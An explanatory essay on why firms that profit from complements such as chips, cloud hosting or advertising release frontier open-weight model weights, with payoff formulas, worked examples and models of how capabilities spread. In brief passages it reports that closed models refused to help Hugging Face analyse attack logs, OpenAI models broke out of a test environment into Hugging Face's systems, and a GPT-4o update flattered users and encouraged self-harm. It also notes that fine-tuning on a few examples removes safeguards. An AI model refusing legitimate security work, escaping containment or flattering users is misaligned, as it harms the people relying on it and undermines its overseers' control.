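# How profits from complements drive the release of frontier AI model weights

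## The claim and the terms it uses

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Strong models are expensive to train. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing alone for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released for free in July 2024, cost about $170 million. One explanation for such releases is that some firms earn most of their profit from things people use together with AI models, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, and good free models bring them more business. If this explanation is right, a cautious developer that withholds a dangerous model only delays the spread of its capabilities until a firm with a reason to publish catches up.

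### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, an explainer for business students, compares them to adjustable dials that together guide the model's responses. Someone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the developer. DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI of Beijing released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Both were frontier models, meaning they were at or near the highest capability available at the time.

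Most frontier models are sold as a service, and customers never receive the weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models run on machines their developers control. Customers pay to use them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor this use, refuse a request, close an account or replace the model overnight.

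Open-weight models are also not necessarily open source, although news coverage often treats the two as the same. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can study and replicate the model. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 meet this definition, but Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen do not. Nvidia's Nemotron models are in between, with much but not all of their training data public. The distinction rarely matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain a model.

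Downloaded weights come with a licence. Permissive licences let anyone use, change and resell the model. Some developers add a revenue gate, a term that requires firms above a revenue threshold to make a separate deal before using the weights commercially. Kimi K3's gate starts at $20 million and applies to companies that run the model as a paid service. A revenue gate lets a developer publish its weights and still charge the large hosts that would otherwise profit from them for free. It will not stop criminals, and Lambert adds that courts have yet to test much of this licensing.

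### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a better one, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working.

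Safeguards do not travel well either. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate filters over what goes in and what comes out. Whoever runs a downloaded model can leave the filters off. Removing the refusals takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such retraining, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work in which fewer than 100 examples undid the protection. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of variants with every guardrail deliberately removed, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

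A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this sharply reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons, and one attempt, on gpt-oss, that failed. It is unclear whether this approach can help with hacking, since attackers and defenders use much the same skills.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that releases its model's weights also loses the ability to detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source, and that its fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, so the admission comes partly from an open-weight developer rather than from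 a competitor selling closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers can also use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, where the closed models' provider cannot monitor them.

Many legitimate users want this independence. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help, so it turned to open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That same month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a prominent sceptic of open release at the frontier, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The dispute is about the strongest models and who decides when one is too dangerous to publish.

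### Complements

A complement is a product whose demand rises when another product gets cheaper or better. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go and book hotels there. Chips complement AI models in the same way. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that "Free AI should be great for chips."

The Miami example comes from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on the blog Joel on Software. Its author, the former Microsoft product manager Joel Spolsky, turned the textbook idea into business advice. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote. They try to get many competitors to offer interchangeable versions of whatever customers buy alongside their product, so that the complement's price falls and demand for their own product rises. Spolsky used the principle to explain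 why IBM, which was becoming a consulting business, spent millions on free software.

Applied to AI, the advice separates firms by where their money comes from. A complement seller earns most of its profit from something used with models, such as Nvidia's chips or Meta's advertising, and little from selling access to the models. A cloud business works in a similar way. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it charges customers for hosting and running them. A model seller, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, earns most of its revenue from paid access to its own models, so a free model of equal quality is a competitor. One participant in the interview study *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said startups are unlikely to publish for this reason, because for a small company "the model itself is all they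 have."

### The five premises

No single author appears to have set out the whole argument. Spolsky wrote two decades before anyone could download a strong language model. Gwern's essay *Laws of Tech* comes closest. In it, Gwern observes that firms selling advertising or hardware release remarkable amounts of AI work, while firms selling access to models release less, but the essay has no premise about safety. Safety researchers have warned that a release is permanent, but they write about the risk, not the profit. The assembled argument has five premises.

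1. Some firm able to train a strong model profits mainly from a complement.
2. Better free models raise demand for that complement.
3. The firm's gain from the extra demand exceeds its own costs.
4. Most of the possible harm falls on others.
5. One release makes the capability available to all.

The capable firm most willing to release its weights therefore sets the pace of capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from the first developer to have it to anyone who wants it.

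Some firms clearly have other businesses that could profit from open model weights, but it is less clear how much of the open frontier these firms account for. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which published several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, are AI laboratories without a large older business, so profit from a complement is not an obvious reason for them to publish. Investors seem to see the difference. Taboga reports that between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Kimi K3 came out, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, fell by 35.1% and shares in Alibaba by 0.7%, and suggests that a conglomerate has other ways to make money from AI when models become cheap. Other news also moved markets on those days, so the figures are suggestive at best. Lambert lists commoditizing complements as one motive for supporting open models, alongside scientific progress, fear of concentrated power and an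 older attachment to software freedom.

In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors concluded that DeepSeek R1, a model so cheap to train and run, meant less demand for hardware. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the following eighteen months, and that people used both open and closed models more. Huang's view that free models sell more chips fits that record better than the market's first reaction did. But AI use was growing fast in any case, and we can't tell from this episode how much of the growth was due to a free model.

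More demand is not enough if the firm gives up more than it gains. The release payoff is the firm's private gain from publishing weights minus its private costs, leaving out harm to others. This payoff depends heavily on the model's marginal contribution, which is how much better it is than the best open-weight model already available. Customers who already have a good free model will not buy many more chips to run a similar one. The firm must also capture the resulting revenue itself. In Gwern's account, Stability AI paid to develop the Stable Diffusion image generators and published them, but found little interest in its own hosting and customisation services. Cheap cloud hosts and specialised competitors took the business, and the chief executive lost his job when the investors' money ran out.

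The premise about harm describes what economists call an externality. If an attacker uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the developer doesn't share it unless a court or legislature makes it pay. Attacks may also hurt developers politically. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects governments to panic and ban open-weight AI after the first serious attacks. A firm that shared his expectation would have a selfish reason to be careful.

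"Available to all" needs the most qualification. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from practical access to it, and calculates that running Llama 3.1-405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at an upfront cost of about $200,000, not counting servers. Kimi K3 has almost seven times as many parameters. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But people can rent the hardware by the hour, and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can transfer much of a large model's skill to a small one. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 that runs on a personal computer. So a release makes a capability available to anyone who can pay for the computing, which costs much less than training the model.

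### A strong version and a weak one

People who make the argument do not always distinguish its strong and weak versions. In the strong version, every firm that profits from complements to its model will release the weights. In the weak version, these firms always have an incentive to release, but other considerations can outweigh it.

A single complement seller that withholds a strong model refutes the strong version of the claim, and Meta did so in April 2026. Xu and colleagues note that it launched its Muse Spark model through its own applications and an API without publishing the weights. By October, Lambert's survey of licences included a Muse Spark Open, with a revenue gate, so Meta evidently still had some incentive to release weights. Model sellers don't always act as their revenues would suggest either. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and AI Frontiers'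 *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) attributes the decision partly to their being less capable than the leading closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.

The weak version fits all of this, but it may fit too easily, since a pull that other forces can outweigh is compatible with almost any record of releases. It can be tested only by comparison. If it is true, complement sellers should publish weights more often than model sellers with models of similar strength, and the models they publish should be closer to the frontier. Closeness to the frontier is usually measured by the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months for the field as a whole.

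A release norm is a shared expectation, without force of law, about which models developers should not publish or what they must do before publishing them. If the strong version of the claim is true, such a norm would fail as soon as one complement seller could build the model. If only the weak version is true, a norm could sometimes change a developer's decision, though it would have to start from very little. Transformer finds no shared standards to guide developers' decisions, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta all signed an industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

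An analyst who keeps the premises and the two versions of the claim separate can determine whether releasing weights is profitable for a given firm, when a given capability will spread, whether the firm with the most to gain from breaking a release norm will follow it, and which policy would work.

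## Working out whether a release pays a given firm

The release payoff depends on five quantities. Publishing a model's weights pays a firm when

**G + S > R + C + P**

G is the added profit on the firm's complement, and S is what the firm gains by weakening its rivals or depending on them less. On the other side of the inequality, R is the profit it gives up on selling the model, C is the cost of making and supporting the model, and P is the expected cost of penalties that fall on the firm itself, such as damages, fines and a worse reputation. Each quantity is measured against the firm's best alternative use of the model, usually selling access to it or keeping it for the firm's own products. Harm to others, H, counts only to the extent that law or norms make it part of P.

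### Estimating each term

G is the extra spending that the release causes, multiplied by the firm's share of the market that receives the spending and by its profit margin there. A firm knows its share and margin, but the extra spending is much harder to estimate, and even complement sellers talk about it in general terms. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, said that the company has a chance to grow whenever AI grows in any direction, though "it's not automatic." He didn't estimate how many chip sales a free model generates.

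Public data don't show how much extra spending a release causes either. Chip demand grew after DeepSeek R1, but Taboga notes that this was partly because reasoning models and agents process more text per task. An analyst should estimate the extra spending as a range and check whether the release pays across all of it.

S has two sources. Releasing a free model can take customers or pricing power from a rival, and it can save the firm from having to buy what the rival sells. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. A large firm that builds its products on someone else's model could save in the same way. But a rival's loss is a poor measure of S. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, fell 17.1% around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot gained only to the extent that MiniMax's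 customers switched to it.

R is easy to overstate for model sellers, because a cheap model of similar quality doesn't take all of a seller's customers. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in 2025 data that closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens (units of text roughly a word long) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers' models. Yet open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Taboga's later figures look worse for the sellers. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their traffic had grown almost fortyfold in eighteen months because the whole market had grown. Customers who stay are paying for things that weights don't include, such as reliable service, connections to their other software and a supplier they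 can hold to a contract.

These figures concern competition from other firms' models. A firm that publishes its own model creates an exact copy of what it sells, so it should expect to lose more, though not necessarily everything. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had more demand than its computers could serve and paused new subscriptions.

For complement sellers, the usual error is the opposite one, underestimating R. R is the profit a firm could have made by selling access, even if it has never sold any. A chip company with the best model in the world would give up a lot of profit by publishing it.

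If the firm has already trained the model, C is the cost of preparing, documenting and supporting the public version. If the firm is deciding whether to train a model in order to publish it, C also includes the cost of training.

P is a probability multiplied by a cost, so a one-in-twenty chance of a $4 billion judgment adds $0.2 billion to P. Misuse is one source of P, and training data is another. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro, noted that publishing training data, as Nvidia does for some Nemotron models, carries legal risk for any company. Regulators can also set P directly, and Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study how developers respond.

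### A worked example

In this invented example, a release adds $20 billion a year to the world's spending on computing and costs the firm $2 billion that it would not otherwise spend. S and P are assumed to be zero for now.

A chip seller has 80% of its market and a 60% margin. Its G is 20 × 0.8 × 0.6, or $9.6 billion, so after the $2 billion cost of the release it gains $7.6 billion in the first year. A cloud firm has 10% of its market and a 30% margin. Its G is 20 × 0.1 × 0.3, or $0.6 billion, so it would lose $1.4 billion and should not release on this ground alone. It would need an S of more than $1.4 billion, perhaps from paying less to an outside supplier of models.

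A model seller has no complement, so its G is zero. If it makes $5 billion a year from selling access and would lose two-fifths of that to hosts running the same weights, R is $2 billion and the release leaves it $4 billion worse off.

The example assumes that the full $20 billion reaches both the cloud market and the chip market. In practice, cloud firms spend some of what customers pay them on buildings and power, and keep some as profit. If only half reached chip makers, the chip seller would gain $4.8 billion, still well above its cost.

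Suppose the release also has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm, H, is then $10 billion, which is more than the chip seller's entire gain. If courts would make the firm pay a tenth of such losses, P is $1 billion and the firm still gains $6.6 billion from the release. Law and norms would have to shift more than three-quarters of the expected harm onto the firm to change its decision.

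### Where such estimates go wrong

The $20 billion figure assumes a model well ahead of anything already free. Analysts who forget the existing free models will credit a release with spending that would have happened without it. As the marginal contribution shrinks, so does the added spending, while the cost of the release stays at $2 billion:

| Computing spend added per year | Chip seller's first-year result | Cloud firm's first-year result |
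|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | +$7.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| $10 billion | +$2.8 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| $4 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| $1 billion | −$1.5 billion | −$2.0 billion |

The chip seller breaks even if the release adds about $4.2 billion, while the cloud firm needs it to add about $67 billion. So even a firm with four-fifths of the chip market has no reason to pay for a model only slightly better than one customers can already download.

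Market share matters just as much. A smaller chip maker with the same 60% margin and 10% of the market would earn $1.2 billion from the release that adds $20 billion in chip sales, which is less than the release costs. It would need a share of about 17% to break even. Both chip makers would gain if another firm paid for the release, so a positive payoff doesn't prove that a given firm will make the release itself.

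The gain also lasts only until another firm publishes a model as good. At $9.6 billion a year, the chip seller needs about two and a half months to recover its $2 billion. Strong free models appear every few months, so a firm that expects a rival's release soon may do better to wait for it.

A simpler mistake is to treat revenue as profit. In this example, the cloud firm's share of the added spending is $2 billion, the same as the cost of the release, so a manager looking at revenue would conclude that the release breaks even. But only $0.6 billion of that revenue is profit. According to Taboga, Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Anyone who treats the extra $38 billion as the return on free models confuses revenue with profit and also credits free models with all the other growth in AI.

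Whether a release pays can depend on how training costs are counted. Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nvidia trains its Nemotron models first of all to learn what chips to build. Supporting outside developers is the project's second purpose. Choices such as how precisely a model stores its numbers have large effects on hardware design, and customers who have studied these choices keep their findings secret because they were expensive to obtain. Nvidia would therefore have to train models even if it published none of them, so most of that cost doesn't belong in C.

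The same correction can make a release profitable for the cloud firm. If the firm spent $1.9 billion of its $2 billion on a model that it would have trained anyway for its own products, C is $0.1 billion and a G of $0.6 billion is enough. Many large technology firms train models for their own use, so this correction probably adds more willing publishers than any plausible change in market share would. If the firm would otherwise have sold access to the model, the profit it gives up must still be counted as R.

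### A larger lead favours staying closed

In Habibi's model (*Open Sourcing GPTs*, 2025), a technology firm publishes its AI model only when its quality lead is below a threshold, because a larger lead makes access more valuable to sell. This is nearly the opposite of the worked example, which suggests that a better model gives a complement seller more reason to publish. Habibi's firm also has a kind of complement, since it owns a share of the applications that use its AI model. It can publish the AI model irreversibly or sell access through an API. Publishing makes the technology improve faster, which benefits the firm through its applications, while selling access brings in money immediately.

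Habibi also finds that a firm's willingness to publish rises with its size up to a point, then falls. A plausible reason is that a firm with few applications gains little from faster progress, while a firm that owns almost all the applications has few outsiders to learn from. The worked example has no turning point because it counts only spending, not what outsiders contribute to the technology.

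The model's parameter values are illustrative, but Habibi also compares it with the record of 86 actual AI models. An AI model whose lead over the best open model was ten points larger on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be published. Models from large technology companies were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than others. The second result gives some support to the weak version of the claim, which predicts that complement sellers publish more often than model sellers with models of similar strength. But "large technology company" is only a rough stand-in for "complement seller", and such companies differ from startups in other ways, including how easily they can absorb a loss.

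Habibi's result conflicts with the worked example because the example set the chip seller's R at zero. If the seller's model were good enough to earn $8 billion a year in access profits, the $7.6 billion surplus would become a $0.4 billion loss. G would also shrink, because serving customers of a paid service takes chips too, and the seller would have made some of those chip sales without a release.

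G also depends on how far the model is ahead of the best free one, while R depends on how far it is ahead of everything on sale, including closed models, since a firm can't charge much for a model when several competitors sell a better one. Publishing therefore pays best for a firm whose model is well ahead of the free models but somewhat behind the closed ones. Premise 3, that the firm's gain from extra demand exceeds its costs, is most likely to hold for such a firm. It is least likely to hold for a firm that reaches a capability first, even if that firm makes its money from chips or advertising.

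### Keeping customers after a release

Alibaba both publishes and sells Qwen, though Habibi treats the two as alternatives. Xu and colleagues model such a developer over two periods. In the first, the developer chooses a high or low fee for its service and a level of openness, which is how much it discloses to help others adapt the model. A second firm, the deployer, decides how much effort to put into an application built on the model. In the second period, a rival developer arrives with a low fee, and the deployer either stays or switches.

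Openness affects the developer in two ways. It makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. It also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later, because the deployer can reuse public tools and configurations. The developer's protection is the deployer's own experience, which lowers the cost of staying. If Q₁ is the deployer's effort in the first period, η₁ the developer's openness and k the strength of this learning effect, the deployer stays when

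**kQ₁ ≥ η₁**

When learning is weak, the developer does best to disclose everything and charge the high fee until the deployer leaves, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, the deployer is worth keeping, so the developer still charges the high fee but discloses only as much as it can without losing the deployer (Defend). When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts the fee. The deployer then uses the model more, learns more and stays even though the developer discloses more (Dominate).

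In one of their illustrations, openness can range from 0 to 1.5, and their formulas put it at 1.5 when k is 0.1, about 0.33 when k is 0.2 and about 1.29 when k is 0.25. A developer's openness can therefore fall sharply and recover as k rises, even if its complement doesn't change. So when a firm becomes less open, that doesn't necessarily mean its complement has stopped being profitable.

A law that requires full openness can leave society worse off. A developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops offering the low fee. At a k of 0.25 in the same illustration, the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the developer's model is easier to adapt. Second-period effort rises from 12.9 to 14.1 because the rival's model is also easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when society loses more in the first period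 than it gains in the second. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

In the basic version of this economic model, the developer earns only its fee, so there is no complement, and the two developers' AI models are equally capable. This version therefore can't be used to test premise 3. It also assumes that the developer can still collect its fee when its AI model is fully open, but customers who have downloaded permissively licensed weights can take them to a cheaper host, as Stability AI's customers did.

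Xu and colleagues come closer to modeling a complement seller when they merge the developer with the deployer. The merged firm earns its money from an application, drops the internal fee and chooses full openness. This is consistent with premise 3, but the merged firm always uses its own model and faces no competing application. It therefore can't lose customers through disclosure, which would be the main worry for a real firm in its position.

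### Gains that arrive later

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, work backwards from what firms actually did. They collected data on 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI published between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 on six features, including its weights, licence and training data, and counted how many developers built on it each month on Hugging Face. They then assumed that every owner had chosen the openness that served it best, so that a little more openness would have cost as much as it brought in:

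**marginal cost = short-run gain + long-run gain**

The short-run gain comes from developers who adopt the model now. The long-run gain comes from using what those developers learn and publish to improve the next model. Jamison and Yu estimate that short-run gains covered less than half of owners' costs at the time, and conclude that owners were mostly investing in the future. A hundred additional developers were associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale where the median model in the sample scored 0.17. That would be a large effect, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak.

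They also find that openness attracts fewer additional developers as models get better. They estimate that the effect falls to zero at a quality score of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the sample, which scored up to 0.575. They suggest that developers can't run the strongest models on their own machines and pay a cloud provider anyway, so openness is worth less to them. This is a second reason, besides Habibi's, to expect less openness near the frontier, but it would not deter a cloud firm that receives those payments.

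Jamison and Yu's model represents profits from complements only through the value of each adopting developer to the AI model's owner. They assume that openness doesn't directly change this value, so a more open AI model can attract more adopters but can't make each of them spend more on hosting. When they estimate the value separately for each owner, only Qwen's is clearly above zero, as one would expect if a cloud business collects its return quickly through hosting fees. Meta also sells complements, but its estimate is close to zero. An advertising business has no such direct way to charge the developers who download its models.

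The split between short-run and long-run gains is uncertain. Jamison and Yu had no data on what openness cost these firms. They inferred the costs by assuming a value of 2.5 per adopter, then used those costs to estimate the same value and got 0.03. They report that repeating the procedure until the two agreed was numerically unstable. The method also assumes that each owner chose well, so the long-run term can include any motive that the short-run term misses, such as attracting researchers or pleasing a government. The finding that short-run gains don't explain these releases is more believable than the exact split.

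The sample also has no chip seller and no closed models. It can help explain why some open models are more open than others, but not why a firm publishes at all. A 2025 theoretical model by Leisten, which Jamison and Yu summarise, comes closest to addressing premise 3 directly. In Leisten's model, publishing pays when services such as hosting are profitable enough and outside developers' applications raise demand for them. This supports the premise under those conditions, but the size of the profit still has to be measured.

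An analyst should therefore estimate G and S over several years, with discounting, and not only for the year of the release. But the long-run gain in Jamison and Yu's estimate is a better next model, and a firm doesn't need a complement to want one. This may be why laboratories without a large older business, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their weights. This motive is less dependable than chip sales, because the next model may be good enough for the firm to sell instead of releasing its weights.

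## When one willing firm is enough

A model's capabilities will spread if publishing it is a good deal for just one of the firms able to do so, even if it is a bad deal for most of them. An analyst therefore has to estimate the payoff for every firm that could build the model, then the chance that at least one of them publishes.

### The chance of at least one release

Suppose five firms can build a model with a certain dangerous capability, and each has a 20% chance of publishing the weights this year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. That leaves a 67% chance of at least one release. For N firms that each publish with probability p,

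**P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Persuading one of the five never to publish lowers the result only to 59%, and persuading three of them still leaves it at 36%.

For the same average chance, a release is more likely when firms' chances are unequal. If one firm has a 90% chance of publishing and the other four have 2.5% each, the average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one release is 91%. Closely studying the firm most willing to publish is therefore more useful than knowing the industry's average attitude.

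The result also depends on whether the firms' decisions are related. In the table, each firm's own chance stays at 20% a year.

| How the five decisions are related | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Exactly one firm publishes each year, and each is equally likely to be the one | 100% |
| The firms decide independently | 67% |
| A common obstacle stops all five in half of all years; in other years each has an independent 40% chance | 46% |
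| A common obstacle stops all five in three-quarters of all years; in other years each has an independent 80% chance | 25% |
| All five always make the same decision | 20% |

A shared government is the most obvious common obstacle. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and all came from firms based in China (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai), according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Beijing could stop all five firms with one order, so they are not five independent chances. At present it encourages them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. But the laboratories began publishing when China had very little policy on the subject. They had to publish to get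 users, attention and feedback, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. They might therefore continue if the government lost interest, though probably not if it forbade them.

Chip supply mostly affects what firms can do. If it tightened, laboratories that train on the same scarce chips would fall behind together, however much they wanted to publish their weights.

A single event, such as a serious attack using a downloaded model or a ban in a large market, could also change many firms' calculations at once. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* (Feng, 2026) describes a debate over such a ban, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered one and decided against it. An American ban wouldn't prevent Chinese laboratories from publishing their models, but it would reduce what they could all gain from American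 users.

### Mistaken optimism and self-interest

The same formula appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers groups in which everyone wants what is best for all rather than for themselves, and any one member can take an action that affects everybody. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing it is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. A real case involved the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

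In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V to the world, which nobody knows. Each of N people sees V plus a random error and acts if the total is positive. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, one person correctly holds back with probability F(−V), so

**P(at least one acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N**

Let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and let V be −1. One person acting alone makes the wrong decision about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Nobody in the group is biased, and their average estimate may be very good, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Bostrom and his co-authors took the idea from auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

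They suggest several remedies. Group members can pool their evidence, or each can ask what it would mean if everyone else were less optimistic. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only when their estimate is at least 1, although a person deciding alone could act on any positive estimate. The group can also agree to decide together. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety at a conference at Asilomar.

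Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support so much restraint. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which most of his colleagues with access presumably thought should stay secret. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission against them, but they had already suggested that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. For model weights, the dispute is about how many releases are harmful on balance, because the curse causes bad decisions only about those releases.

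A complement seller can publish harmful weights without misjudging anything. The chip seller in the earlier worked example gains $7.6 billion from a release whose expected harm to others is $10 billion, and it could know both numbers exactly and still publish.

Better information therefore has different effects in the two cases. If five well-meaning people halve their errors in the example above, the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts falls from 58% to 11%. If the chip seller halves its uncertainty about the harm to others, its decision stays the same unless it has to pay for some of that harm. A vote among the firms able to publish wouldn't help much either if most of them profit from publishing. Bostrom and colleagues discuss extending the vote to everyone the action affects, and their principle of restraint covers only people "acting out of concern for the common good."

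The auction version of the curse fits complement sellers better. Firms will differ in their estimates of the extra demand a free model creates, and the one with the highest estimate is the most likely to publish its weights. It may lose money, as Stability AI did. The loss may discourage other firms from doing the same, but the weights remain public.

An executive who stands to gain from a release may also sincerely underestimate its danger. Evidence can persuade a firm that is honestly mistaken, but one that understands the harm and profits anyway will respond only to a change in its costs. The two kinds of firm are hard to tell apart from outside.

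### Why a willing firm may wait

One release is also enough for all the other complement sellers. If Moonshot publishes a strong model, Nvidia can sell chips to run it and Microsoft can rent out servers, without paying for the training. So each might prefer to wait for somebody else's free model.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep non-payers out. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the supply of such goods depends on how individual contributions combine. The usual theory adds them up. Under his weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. He found that, compared with the usual theory, people tend to undersupply the good less under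 the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the theory.

Free models come close to the best-shot case, because customers who have the best one get little from the second best. Suppose each of five identical firms gains $4 billion if anyone publishes, and publishing costs the publisher $2 billion. A firm would rather pay and keep $2 billion than have no free model at all, but it would most like another firm to pay. If they can't coordinate, each ends up publishing with a probability that makes the others indifferent between paying and waiting. Waiting saves $2 billion but loses $4 billion if all four others also wait, so firms are indifferent when the chance of that is one half. Each firm then publishes with a probability of about 16%,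 and the chance of at least one release is 58%. With a cost c and a gain g for each of N firms,

**P(at least one release) = 1 − (c/g)^(N/(N − 1))**

With two firms the chance of a release is 75%, and a firm that knows it is alone will certainly publish. Adding willing firms therefore makes a release less likely. In the first formula, adding firms made a release more likely because each firm's chance of publishing didn't depend on how many others there were. Game theorists call this situation, in which more willing firms make a release less likely, the volunteer's dilemma.

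Waiting matters much less when publishing is cheap. If the five firms have already trained suitable models for their own products and can publish them for $0.1 billion each, the chance of a release rises to 99%. The dilemma mainly affects models that somebody would have to train specifically to give away.

Firms also differ in how much they lose by waiting. The chip seller in the worked example needs two and a half months to recover its cost. The cloud firm would need 40 months, so it nearly always loses little by waiting. If every other firm is like the cloud firm, the chip seller knows that nobody else will pay, so it publishes the weights itself.

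Microsoft's position resembles the cloud firm's. As McGraw Hill explains, its cloud and software businesses can benefit from a variety of models, and Microsoft doesn't have to make them all. Nvidia looks more like the chip seller. The newsletter A Letter a Day cites a $26 billion Nvidia investment in open-weight research and development as an example of "layer defense", its term for much the same strategy that Spolsky described. The newsletter argues that the money closed laboratories take from customers doesn't reach chip makers. This goes too far, since closed laboratories need chips too, but Nvidia's market share gives it an unusually strong reason not to wait for other firms to act.

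A firm may also want a model from its own country. Nvidia's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, presents open weights partly as a benefit to the American economy. A Chinese model doesn't serve that purpose, however good it is. An American ban on Chinese models would strengthen this motive, because American chip and cloud companies could no longer rely on Moonshot to supply their domestic customers. One of them might then pay for a release it would otherwise have left to someone else.

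A firm that waits also has to accept another developer's choices about the model's size, the languages it handles and the hardware it runs on. This matters little to a cloud company that can host almost any model, but it could matter a lot to a chip company, whose sales could fall if a popular free model were designed around a competitor's chips.

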